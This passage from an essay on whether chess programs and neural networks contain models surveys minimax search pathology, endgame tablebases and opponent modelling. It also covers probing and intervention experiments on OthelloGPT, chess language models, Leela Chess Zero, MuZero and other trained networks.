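The true values of positions can't conflict in this way. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, defines them by the minimax rule, carried all the way to the end of the game. If u(s) is the true value of an unfinished position s for the player about to move, and s′ runs over the positions that one move can produce, then:

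u(s) = the largest value of −u(s′)

A position is won exactly when at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Someone who knew the true value of every position would gain nothing by searching more deeply, because the search would return the value they already knew.

Some games have a simple formula for the true value of a position. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon describes a rule that uses the pile sizes written in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win.

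With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player about to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every column has an even number of ones. Any move the opponent makes will leave some column odd again. Engineers had built a machine that used this rule to play Nim perfectly, looking only one move ahead.

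Shannon's chess formula gives a score of +9 to a position from which every line of play leads to a score of −191 two plies later. Because the formula's scores are inconsistent with each other, searching ahead can change the score a position receives.

To be right, a function must satisfy Nau's equation everywhere and give the correct values for finished games. A function that gave 0 to every position, finished or not, would satisfy the equation but be useless, much like the map that sends every state of the counter to the same place. The results of finished games fix the values of positions one move from the end, which fix the values of positions two moves from the end, and so on, so only one function meets both requirements.

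### Perfect answers from a table

Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that would give the correct move in every position, but dismissed it because there are about 10⁴³ positions. When few pieces are left, the dictionary is small enough to build. Programmers start with all the checkmates, mark the positions from which a player can reach one on the next move, and keep working backwards. The resulting endgame tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

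A program with a tablebase doesn't need to search in these endings, but it needs more than a record of which positions are won. With a king and rook against a king, many moves keep the win, and a program that chose among them at random might move the rook back and forth until the game was a draw. Tablebases therefore also record a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate, so that the program can choose a move that reduces that distance.

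Players that handle the same ending equally well can work very differently inside. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that forced checkmate with a king and rook by following explicit rules, without a table or search.

A tablebase is an excellent model, in Minsky's sense, of the endings it covers, because it answers any question about who will win. Whether it meets Shea's requirement, that relations among the inner states must affect what the system does, depends on how a program uses it. A program that looks up the best move in Shannon's dictionary treats each entry separately, like a monkey that responds to each alarm call without comparing their pitches. A program that looks up each position's distance to mate compares the distances to find the position closest to mate. Only the second program would meet the requirement, even though both could play identical moves from tables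 built by the same calculation.

### When deeper search makes play worse

Search changes an evaluation function's scores because the function is inconsistent, but the changes may not improve them. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal analysed a simple mathematical model of minimax search in 1980 and was surprised to find that it produced scores somewhat less reliable than the raw scores it was given.

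A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position has two moves and is won or lost for the player to move. The program looks one ply ahead, and its evaluation function gets 10% of positions wrong at random.

- If both moves lose, it reports a loss only if it scores both resulting positions correctly, so it is wrong 19% of the time.
- If exactly one move wins, it is wrong only if it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, which happens 9% of the time.
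- If both moves win, it is wrong only if it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time.

Suppose also that 38% of positions are lost for the player to move, which keeps that share the same at every level of the tree. The program's average error is 10% without search, 11.7% after searching one ply, and 14.1% after searching two.

In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that for infinitely many game trees, deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. The deeper the program searches, the more likely all the moves are to get the same score, in which case the program must choose at random.

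Nau later compared two invented games, both played on a grid of 1s and −1s. The players take turns cutting what is left of the grid into strips and keeping one, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until a single cell remains and decides the winner. In a P-game, the numbers in the cells are random. In an N-game, Nau assigned 1 or −1 at random to each possible move, and the sum of the numbers for the moves leading to a cell determines who wins there. Positions reached by mostly the same moves therefore tend to be about equally good.

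The evaluation function was the share of favourable cells. Nau gave the program one winning move and one losing move to choose between, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results of 3,200 trials for each game, with seven moves left and five options at each:

| Depth of search | Correct choices, P-games | Correct choices, N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
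| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In the P-games, the program did worse with each extra ply of search until it searched to within one move of the end. When there were two options per turn instead of five, deeper search helped even in P-games, and the program chose correctly 76.2% of the time at one ply and 81.1% at five.

Chess programs play better when they search more deeply. Nau explains this by arguing that chess resembles the N-game. A single move usually changes a position only a little, so strong positions mostly lead to other strong positions, and errors are not independent.

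Nau reports Judea Pearl's result that, for one class of games, the evaluation function's error would have to fall by more than half with every ply to keep deeper search from making play worse. The problem disappeared when Pearl added early wins and losses at random throughout the tree. Chess has plenty of these early endings, since a player can blunder into checkmate at almost any stage. Abramson tested the idea in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, first published in 1985) by running a program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels.

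Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, argues that deeper search can help even without similarity or early endings. Beal's model has only two values, win and loss, and makes every position equally easy to misjudge. Luštrek let positions have any value, with random errors of a typical size. As a game goes on, more positions become clearly won or lost, and an error of that size rarely makes a hopeless position look like a winning one. In this model deeper search helps. It hurts again if the scores can take only a few different values, and this is more likely when each position offers more moves.

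These explanations are compatible, and chess satisfies the conditions of all three. They also show that whether search improves a score depends on the game and on the kind of errors the function makes. Nau avoided the problem in the smaller P-games, which have two options per turn, by replacing minimax with a method that treats scores as independent probabilities of winning and multiplies them. This method chose correctly more often than minimax but won at most 55% of games against it, because winning requires many good choices in a row.

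In 1994, Beal and Martin Smith replaced a chess program's evaluation function with random numbers, so its scores contained no information about the position. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that deeper search still led to better play. A likely reason is that a player with more moves has more random numbers to choose from. The best of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1 is about 0.95 on average, while the best of five is about 0.83. The search therefore favours positions in which the program has many moves and the opponent has few, which is usually an advantage in chess.

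### What the evaluation function models

Shannon's formula loses information about the position. A score of +3 could mean an extra bishop or three extra pawns. But the commuting equation requires the current score to determine what scores can come next, and it doesn't. Of two positions that score +9, one can lead to an easy win and the other to immediate checkmate against the side that is ahead. The score is more like the reading on kitchen scales, which Ramsey would call a detector.

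The formula does not model the search it replaces either, because nothing in the sum corresponds to a move or a reply. It only approximates the search's result. Minsky would still call it a model for someone who only wants to know who is ahead.

The score may be closer to a forecast of how imperfect players will get on. It isn't a straightforward approximation of the true value, which can only be a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect, who look at the pieces before the first move, and then one resigns or they agree to a draw. For such players an extra pawn that is enough to win is as good as an extra queen, but the queen makes winning much easier for everyone else, which is why a useful score has many values.

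The coefficients are a better candidate for a model. Shannon says the principles behind them are generalisations from large numbers of games. The numbers 9, 5, 3 and 1 correspond to how much a queen, a rook, a bishop and a pawn usually contribute to winning, and the program uses their relative sizes to choose moves. To decide whether to give up a queen for a rook and a bishop, it compares 9 with 8. If someone swapped the values of the queen and the pawn, it would give up a queen to win a pawn.

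The coefficients can also be wrong about a particular position, for example when pawns hem in a bishop. The program applies them even to positions that never occur. The coefficients pass all four tests as a small model of the pieces' strength. Kühne could accept them as a model too, because they leave out everything else about the game.

### The shallower call

When a chess program calls itself with less lookahead, the inner search returns a number, which the program treats as the value of the position. While calculating that number, the search also picks a best move for each side. The defender in the LessWrong exchange took those moves to be predictions of what the program would do.

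A chess program's inner search often predicts the program's own later moves well. It uses the same rules and formula as the later search, so it passes the correspondence test. It can also be wrong, and it concerns turns that haven't happened yet. The remaining test is whether the program's success depends on the inner search matching the program's later choices.

In the earlier example, a one-ply search recommends capturing a defended pawn with the queen. When the program reaches that position, it might search three plies and detect the danger, or it might still search only one.

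| Inner search recommends | What the program later does | Was it right about itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the pawn | Declines to capture | No | It keeps its queen |
| Capturing the pawn | Captures the pawn | Yes | It loses its queen |

The rat found food when its map matched the maze, but the program does badly when its forecast of itself comes true. In both rows, the inner search overrated the position by counting a pawn that the program couldn't safely take. It is this mistake about chess that can lead the program to choose a bad move now. Correcting it would help in both cases, whereas making the program's later behaviour match the forecast would only make it lose the queen.

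The inner search mainly represents the play that would follow if both sides chose well. It represents the program's own future moves only because the program will also try to choose well.

A program would sometimes benefit from predicting its own play. A king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king, but it can take more than 30 moves, and a program that searches six plies with Shannon's formula is unlikely to find the way. Suppose the program can choose between this ending and one with a queen instead of the bishop and knight. Both endings are won, so their true values are equal, but an accurate forecast of the program's own play would favour the queen. The ordinary inner search may also favour the queen, but only because the formula values a queen at 9 and a bishop and knight at 6 together, without estimating which ending the program can win.

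The inner search leaves out some lookahead, and a programmer can use it to guess the program's next move. Neither fact shows that the program uses the search to guess its own next move.

### The opponent as the same program

Minimax search also uses the program's own evaluation function to choose the opponent's replies. Carmel and Markovitch describe this assumption in two ways. They say in *The M\* Algorithm* (1994) that minimax assumes the opponent uses the same strategy as the player, and in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (1996) that it assumes the player knows nothing about how the opponent decides.

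The later description fits the usual justification for minimax. In the example at the beginning, move A is worth 3 or 5 and move B is worth 2 or 9, depending on the opponent's reply. The program plays A because, if the scores are right, A guarantees at least 3 whatever the opponent does. This guarantee doesn't require a model of the opponent. If the opponent chooses the reply worth 5, the prediction that it would choose the reply worth 3 was wrong, but the program is better off.

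Suppose, though, that the program has evidence that a particular rival's evaluation function overvalues extra pawns. After move B, the rival will take a pawn and allow the position that is worth 9 to the program. The program should then play B.

Carmel and Markovitch's M\* search simulates the opponent's choice with the opponent's evaluation function, then scores the result with the program's own. They define a player as a strategy together with a model of the opponent, who is also a player and so may have a model of the first. Their program can learn a fixed opponent's search depth and evaluation function from its past moves. If the learner's features include all those the opponent uses, it needs only a few examples to build a model that agrees with the opponent almost perfectly.

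This model passes every test, including the one the shallower call fails. But if the rival has stopped overrating pawns, move B will bring 2 instead of the guaranteed 3. Carmel and Markovitch's experiments show that an inaccurate model can do harm. Even a correct model usually requires more search. An ordinary program can skip the position worth 9 once it has found the reply worth 2, but M\* usually has to examine both because it can't use the program's own scores to predict the opponent's choice.

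M\* is a generalisation of minimax, so if the rival uses the same strategy as the program, the two methods can carry out the same calculation. For Minsky, they would then be equally good models of the rival. Dretske could distinguish them, because M\* learned the rival's evaluation function from the rival's moves, whereas minimax would have used the same function against anybody.

The critic in the exchange had never heard of a program that tracked an opponent's style recursively. M\* search comes close, because its model of the opponent can include the opponent's model of the program. That inner model describes the program's own way of playing as the opponent sees it. If it is wrong, the program will misjudge how the opponent will respond.

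### Predicting how people go wrong

The critic wanted the self in a chess program to be the character of its algorithm, such as whether it plays aggressively. Shannon's program has such a character. Raising the penalties for weak pawns makes it a positional player, and examining forcing moves more deeply makes it a tactical one. But a program can have a high coefficient without having a record that the coefficient is high, just as a person can always play aggressively without knowing it.

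Some researchers have built models of players' characters, though of human ones. Kenneth Regan, who uses statistics to detect cheating at chess, describes a player with a few numbers. In Regan's *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), these include sensitivity, s, which measures how well the player notices small differences between moves, and consistency, c, which governs large mistakes. A strong engine first scores every legal move. If p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, and x is how much worse another move is, then the other move's probability is:

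p = p₁ raised to the power e^((x/s)^c)

For a move that is just as good as the best one, the power is 1 and the probabilities are equal. Suppose there are only two legal moves and the power is 2. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the player chooses the better move about 62% of the time. A more sensitive player has a lower s, so the same difference between the moves might give a power of 4, and the player would choose the better move about 72% of the time. In Regan's data, s was between 0.13 and 0.14 for strong amateurs, and just over 0.06 for the best players in the world.

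This version always makes the engine's best move the most likely one, but real players fall into traps, so Regan added a measure of how good a move looks early in the engine's search compared with later. The new model matched the overall statistics of 26,450 positions closely, but some of its individual predictions were absurd. In one well-known position, it assigned almost no probability to a rook move that 94 of 911 players had chosen. Regan compares the model to a box of stopped watches whose times have the same spread as the times of runners in a race. The box fits the race as a whole even though none of the watches timed a runner.

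Regan's later lecture notes, *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, describe a more stable version. It is based on the idea that weaker players are more easily "diverted by shiny objects" but don't prefer weaker moves. It gives the highest probability to an inferior move in 10 to 20% of positions.

The notes also bear on the defender's idea that a shallower search can represent a player. Regan tried to give each player a "habitual depth of search", but the calculation for fitting it to the data failed. The engine's scores at lower depths still helped predict which bad moves would tempt people. So a shallow search seems to capture something about weaker players, though we shouldn't expect a person to play like the same engine with less lookahead.

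In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented the Maia networks, which predict the move a person would make, whether or not it is good. Each network learned from the games of online players at one skill level.

These are all models of a type of player. They leave out nearly everything about the individual, as Kühne's definition requires, and still apply to positions nobody has seen before. The critic would presumably accept them as models. But they belong to the people who use them, such as a tournament official looking for cheats. A chess program would have a self-model of this kind only if it had and consulted such a description of its own play.

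### Forecasting the winner without the moves

A record of traits can also predict some things better than a step-by-step simulation. Suppose you are watching two players who are much better than you. If you guess each move in turn until the end of the game, you will be simulating a game between two people like you. If the position is level, your simulation will probably favour neither side.

If you know two chess players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, you can forecast the winner even though you can't forecast the moves. A player rated 200 points above their opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points.

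In chess, a statistical summary can be better than a simulation as well as take less computation, because it includes how good the players are and the simulation doesn't. For a gas in a box, physicists know how molecules collide, so a simulation that started from accurate positions could in principle follow each molecule. They use statistical summaries because the simulation would take too long.

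The advantage of ratings disappears if the simulation is good enough. Someone with the code of two chess programs and enough time could run the game to its end and know the result, while the ratings would give only the odds. The ratings also contain no information about the next move, so they can't help a program choose one.

This supports the critic's view that a short description of a player's character is itself a model, and sometimes a better one than the detailed simulation. It doesn't rule out the simulation as a model, and each can be used to answer questions that the other can't.

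### A verdict on the exchange

The defender claimed that a chess program uses itself as a model of itself. This requires counting as a model anything a system can use to find out what would happen without trying it, even if it isn't abstract. That is a reasonable use of the word, close to Minsky's. The claim also requires the program to use its inner search to predict what it will do, which is mostly false for ordinary minimax search. The program uses the inner search to find out what a position is worth, and correctly predicting its own mistake does not help it.

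The critic denied that the inner searches were models of any kind, because they involve no abstraction. This argument relies on a definition like Kühne's, which the defender could reject. It also goes too far, since the program's board, its rules and the values of its pieces all pass the four tests. The critic was right that the inner search isn't a self-model, but a better reason is that the program's success doesn't depend on whether the search matches its later choices.

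The defender could appeal to Dennett's view and say that the program has a self-model if describing it that way helps us predict its moves. That description does help a little, since the inner search often picks the move that the program later plays. But we can predict the same behaviour by describing the program as looking for the best move, without mentioning a self.

A small change to the program would make the defender right. Suppose the program is short of time and can search only two plies on its next turn. An ordinary program doesn't account for this limit, so it plays the move it would have played anyway. A modified program might work out which complicated positions it would misplay at that depth and choose a quieter one. If an engineer gave it the wrong depth for its next search, it would steer into positions it couldn't handle or avoid ones it could.

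## Experiments on trained networks

Programmers choose a neural network's task and its arrangement of simple units, but its inner workings come from training, which adjusts millions of numbers until the network does the task well. Researchers can read these numbers, but they have no labels to explain what they do. A network that plays legal moves in a board game may keep track of the board, or it may rely on shortcuts that happen to work in the games it was trained on, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which.

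### Probes, interventions and new tasks

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from these numbers, such as whether a square is empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it can find more facts, but it is also more likely to compute an answer that the network itself hasn't computed. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

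A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Security footage that shows a clock contains the time, but the camera doesn't use it.

To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers intervene by changing some activations and seeing how the output changes. The output has to change in the right way, since pulling out a fuse stops a radio even though the fuse doesn't represent the music. The result is much more informative if editing a network's record of one board square makes the network choose moves that would be legal if the square had really changed.

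Researchers can also test a network on a task unlike those it trained on. Success suggests that it has learned something general. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network could contain an accurate model and not apply it to the new task.

### The Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

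Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the type used in chatbots on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations*. Each move was written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

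The network could not have memorised its answers. Li and colleagues trained another network without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Nonlinear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the adjustment and 2.68 without it.

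The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. A network that only matched its input to familiar move sequences would have had no sequence to match to these boards.

### Mine and yours

In the original experiments, linear probes trained to classify discs by colour had error rates that never fell below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, whichever colour that player has. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while those for black, white and empty stayed at about 75%.

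A linear probe can't easily translate between the mine/yours code and the black/white code. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or yours and White is to move, and no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives the right color in every case.

The simpler code also made editing easier. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02 errors.

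A low score may therefore mean only that researchers have described the target differently from the network. A high score can also mislead if something simpler would explain it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the Othello probes against stricter baselines. The linear probe for black and white was right about 74% of the time, but information about where players had placed discs, without their colours, would be enough to explain that score. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the same baseline and a perfect score. So the evidence for an inner board has held up, and it is strongest for the mine-and-theirs code that Nanda and colleagues found.

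Probes can also pick up accidental correlations. To avoid this problem, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello and compared their activations directly. After a simple transformation to align them, the features of different networks were very similar. This makes the features less likely to be quirks of one network, though it doesn't show what the networks use them for.

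In the same experiments, under 0.1% of next moves were illegal when the networks had trained on all the random games, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. For networks trained on human games, the two-move error rate was between about 22% and 37%.

### A chess network that reads text

The Othello results depended on training with random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) reported that attempts to edit the board in a network trained on human games had gone poorly, and suspected that the human games were too few. Karvonen switched to chess and used 16 million games from the online chess site Lichess, 120 times as many as in the collection of human Othello games. The network read each game as text, one character at a time, and learned to predict the next character.

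The larger of Karvonen's two networks made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. A linear probe was 99.6% accurate at identifying which piece, if any, stood on each square, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's inner board, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The table gives the share of the network's moves that were legal on the real board and on a board without the piece.

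| Network's inner board | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

This is close to the experiment that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could only imagine for the rat's map. The network does well when its inner board matches the board used to judge its moves, and worse when the two differ. The match isn't perfect. Deleting one pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct, so the edit itself probably caused some of the remaining errors.

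The network had also learned to represent players' skill. A probe on its activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Adding this difference to the network's activations raised its win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

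A likely explanation is that the random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The network therefore has what the critic in the LessWrong exchange wanted from a chess program, a record of a player's character that affects play. But this record describes whichever players are in the text, and the experiment doesn't show that the network treats it as a fact about itself.

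### A board made from local rules

A person following an Othello game would update the board after each move. The network can't do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need a layer for each move. A game can have 60 moves, and the network has eight layers.

Much of OthelloGPT's computation seems to consist of rules about particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that earlier researchers had decoded. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and other parts of the network have to compensate.

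Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they built a short decision tree that predicts its activation from facts about the board. In the fifth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-explained units with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those units.

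They also silenced only the units that respond to one way of making a square legal, such as a particular diagonal of discs. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of those where a different pattern did. The effect is specific but usually incomplete, so the network must have other ways of predicting the same moves.

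The network may sometimes predict legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, it often settled on the legal moves before the layer where its representation of the board was first fully correct. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rough rule could be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in these positions still changed its predictions to match, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

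The local rules explain how the network produces its record of the board, though people sometimes present them as an alternative to a model of the board. A thousand crude rules can still produce an accurate record, just as an emulator of an arm could be a long table. If a rule is missing, the resulting gap should appear in unusual positions.

There are signs of such gaps. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, although its first choice is nearly always legal. Cao and colleagues also found that activations change in a recognisable way when the network receives an illegal move. A measure of the size of this change was higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% after a further transformation of the activations.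 They have not yet shown that the network uses this information to avoid illegal moves.

### Leela's look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, combines search with a neural network. Without search, the network can still choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, and it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess when it plays this way. It receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to work out where the pieces are. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network considers future moves during that single pass.

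The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. The checkmate is the third move, counting Black's capture as the second.

Leela has a separate list of activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and copied the activations of one square from the changed position into the original. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would land, the odds of the right first move fell on average by enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. For the most important of the other squares not directly involved in the first move or the change, the average drop would turn 50% into 37%.

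One number in the network controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%. It mattered much more than the other 4,095 numbers in the same component combined. A simple probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

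Jenner and colleagues did not work out what algorithm Leela uses or test whether it compares several lines of play. Their puzzles are also unusual in that the first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

A sceptic can accept this and still deny that Leela calculates, because an experienced player recognises a standard sacrifice without working through it, and the square of a later move also matters for recognising the pattern. One critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. If Leela calculated, it should have found short checkmates easier than long ones, but it found the first move of the longer ones more often. It also gave White only about a 40% chance of winning when it had found the winning move, compared with about 30% when it hadn't.

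These results suggest that Leela often picks the right move without computing the follow-up moves that make it win, but they don't show that it never looks ahead. Composed problems may be so hard that Leela's successes on them are partly luck, which is why Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that a weaker network could solve. Both sides can agree that recognising patterns accounts for most of Leela's strength.

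Later studies have added to the evidence for look-ahead and limited the conclusions it supports. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evaluates more than one line, but that its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation into simpler pathways and found that it evaluates tactical considerations in parallel.

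*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads off, for each layer, the move that Leela would play if its calculation stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, including some with a checkmate two moves away, the move from an intermediate layer was right but the final output was wrong.

Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved, and blocking the flow of information between the two squares again made the right move less likely. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and many of the solutions were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. With the same adjustment, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved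 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

So an observer who judged Leela only by its moves would wrongly conclude that it had not found these solutions, while one who detected the look-ahead but investigated no further would have predicted the wrong moves.

### Chess without search

Google DeepMind trained a network to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish, a chess program. The paper, now titled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first appeared with a claim to grandmaster-level chess without search. As Goldberg (2024) describes in a critique, the researchers took 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend up to 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced about 15 billion examples. The network learned to give the same estimates, and it plays the move with the highest one.

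Readers disagreed about how well the network plays chess. Its Lichess rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 when it played mostly other programs. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* argued that the lower rating might mean it played well below grandmaster level, and that people who challenge programs online are not typical opponents. One of the network's developers replied that it had lost only two of 365 games against people and had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz, a form of chess that leaves players little time to calculate, and the critic accepted the reply. The evidence supports grandmaster strength at blitz.

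Part of the gap between the ratings arises because the network sometimes fails to finish won games. It sorts chances of winning into 128 ranges, so it can't distinguish between moves with a chance above about 99.2%. With a king and rook against a lone king, it can wander between winning positions without giving checkmate. People tend to resign such games, but programs play on and sometimes escape with a draw. A tablebase avoids the problem by recording the distance to checkmate. DeepMind's researchers instead let Stockfish finish some won games, which reintroduces search.

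The network's input also includes only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Goldberg concludes that the network has not learned all the rules of chess, and that it learned from the results of extensive search, not just from games.

The network's outputs approximate Stockfish's, but this doesn't show how the network works inside. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may have learned some look-ahead, which is something like searching, even though it runs without a search program.

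### What MuZero's model can predict

DeepMind's MuZero searches using a model it has learned. *Proper Value Equivalence* explains that MuZero's training uses sequences of moves the program has played, and teaches the model to predict the rewards and values that matter for planning. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board.

A planner has to predict what would happen if it played differently. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model does this and found that it is poor at evaluating ways of playing that weren't in its training. This limits how much planning can improve on the way MuZero already plays.

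MuZero plays well anyway, partly because it also learns which moves look promising and concentrates its search on them. Its model tends to be more accurate for those moves. For example, a model trained on strong chess might evaluate sensible moves well but predict very poorly what follows if both sides start giving away pieces. That would hardly matter in a game, but it would matter to someone using the model to study beginners' mistakes.

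MuZero's difficulty is a practical example of Grimm and colleagues' result about value equivalence. Its model works for policies close to those it trained on, but little in its training prepared it for others.

### Taxi routes and orbits

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave directions that a driver could follow. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that don't exist, and the networks performed badly when detours forced them off their usual routes.

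The tests rely on a requirement like the one that defines causal states. If two routes reach the same junction and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. A network that accepts a left turn after one route but rejects it after the other does not treat the junction as one place, even if its usual journeys are all correct.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. Cao and colleagues report that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these faults.

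That comparison partly answers the claim that networks of this type can't learn a coherent map. Random games reach many odd positions, while expert games and taxi routes cover only a small part of what is possible. Training a network only on sensible journeys does little to make it represent the rest of the city correctly. This explains the errors in its map, but they still matter because people often need a map when the usual route is closed.

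*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper from the same line of work, studies a network trained on planetary orbits. Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton later explained them by a force. The network predicted paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then gave it the new task of predicting the force on a planet, to see what assumptions its predictions would reflect beyond its training. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best summarised them made no sense as a law of gravity.

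There are at least two ways to defend the network. First, it only had to predict paths, and Kepler did that without a law of gravity, so it may still have a model of orbits, one more like his. Second, the test required the network to learn a new task, and it could fail at that while containing useful information, much as Leela can find a checkmate and then play a different move.

The researchers answer the first defence by showing that networks that did better on their tests also did better at learning other tasks that depend on the same underlying facts. So for someone who wants to use a network beyond the predictions it was trained on, it matters whether it has Newton's model or a substitute that works only for paths. The second defence remains open until someone edits whatever the network contains and sees how its predictions change.

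### The four tests applied to networks

| Inner state or model | Correspondence | Use depends on it | Possible error | Target absent or imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board in the Othello and chess language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Leela's future moves | Yes, in selected puzzles | Yes, in selected puzzles | Yes, after editing | Yes |
| MuZero's learned model | For values, near its usual play | Yes | Yes | Yes |
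| DeepMind's chess network | Shown only for its outputs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Orbit network | For paths, not forces | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The board codes have the best evidence on the first three tests, because researchers have changed single squares in them and predicted what the networks would do. An edited network is also a clear case of error, since its moves fit a board that differs from the one in the game. It is less certain that the codes pass the remaining test. The networks are never given a board, but they track the game from its moves, as a satellite navigation system tracks a car. Nobody has shown that they also represent the boards that would result from moves not yet played.

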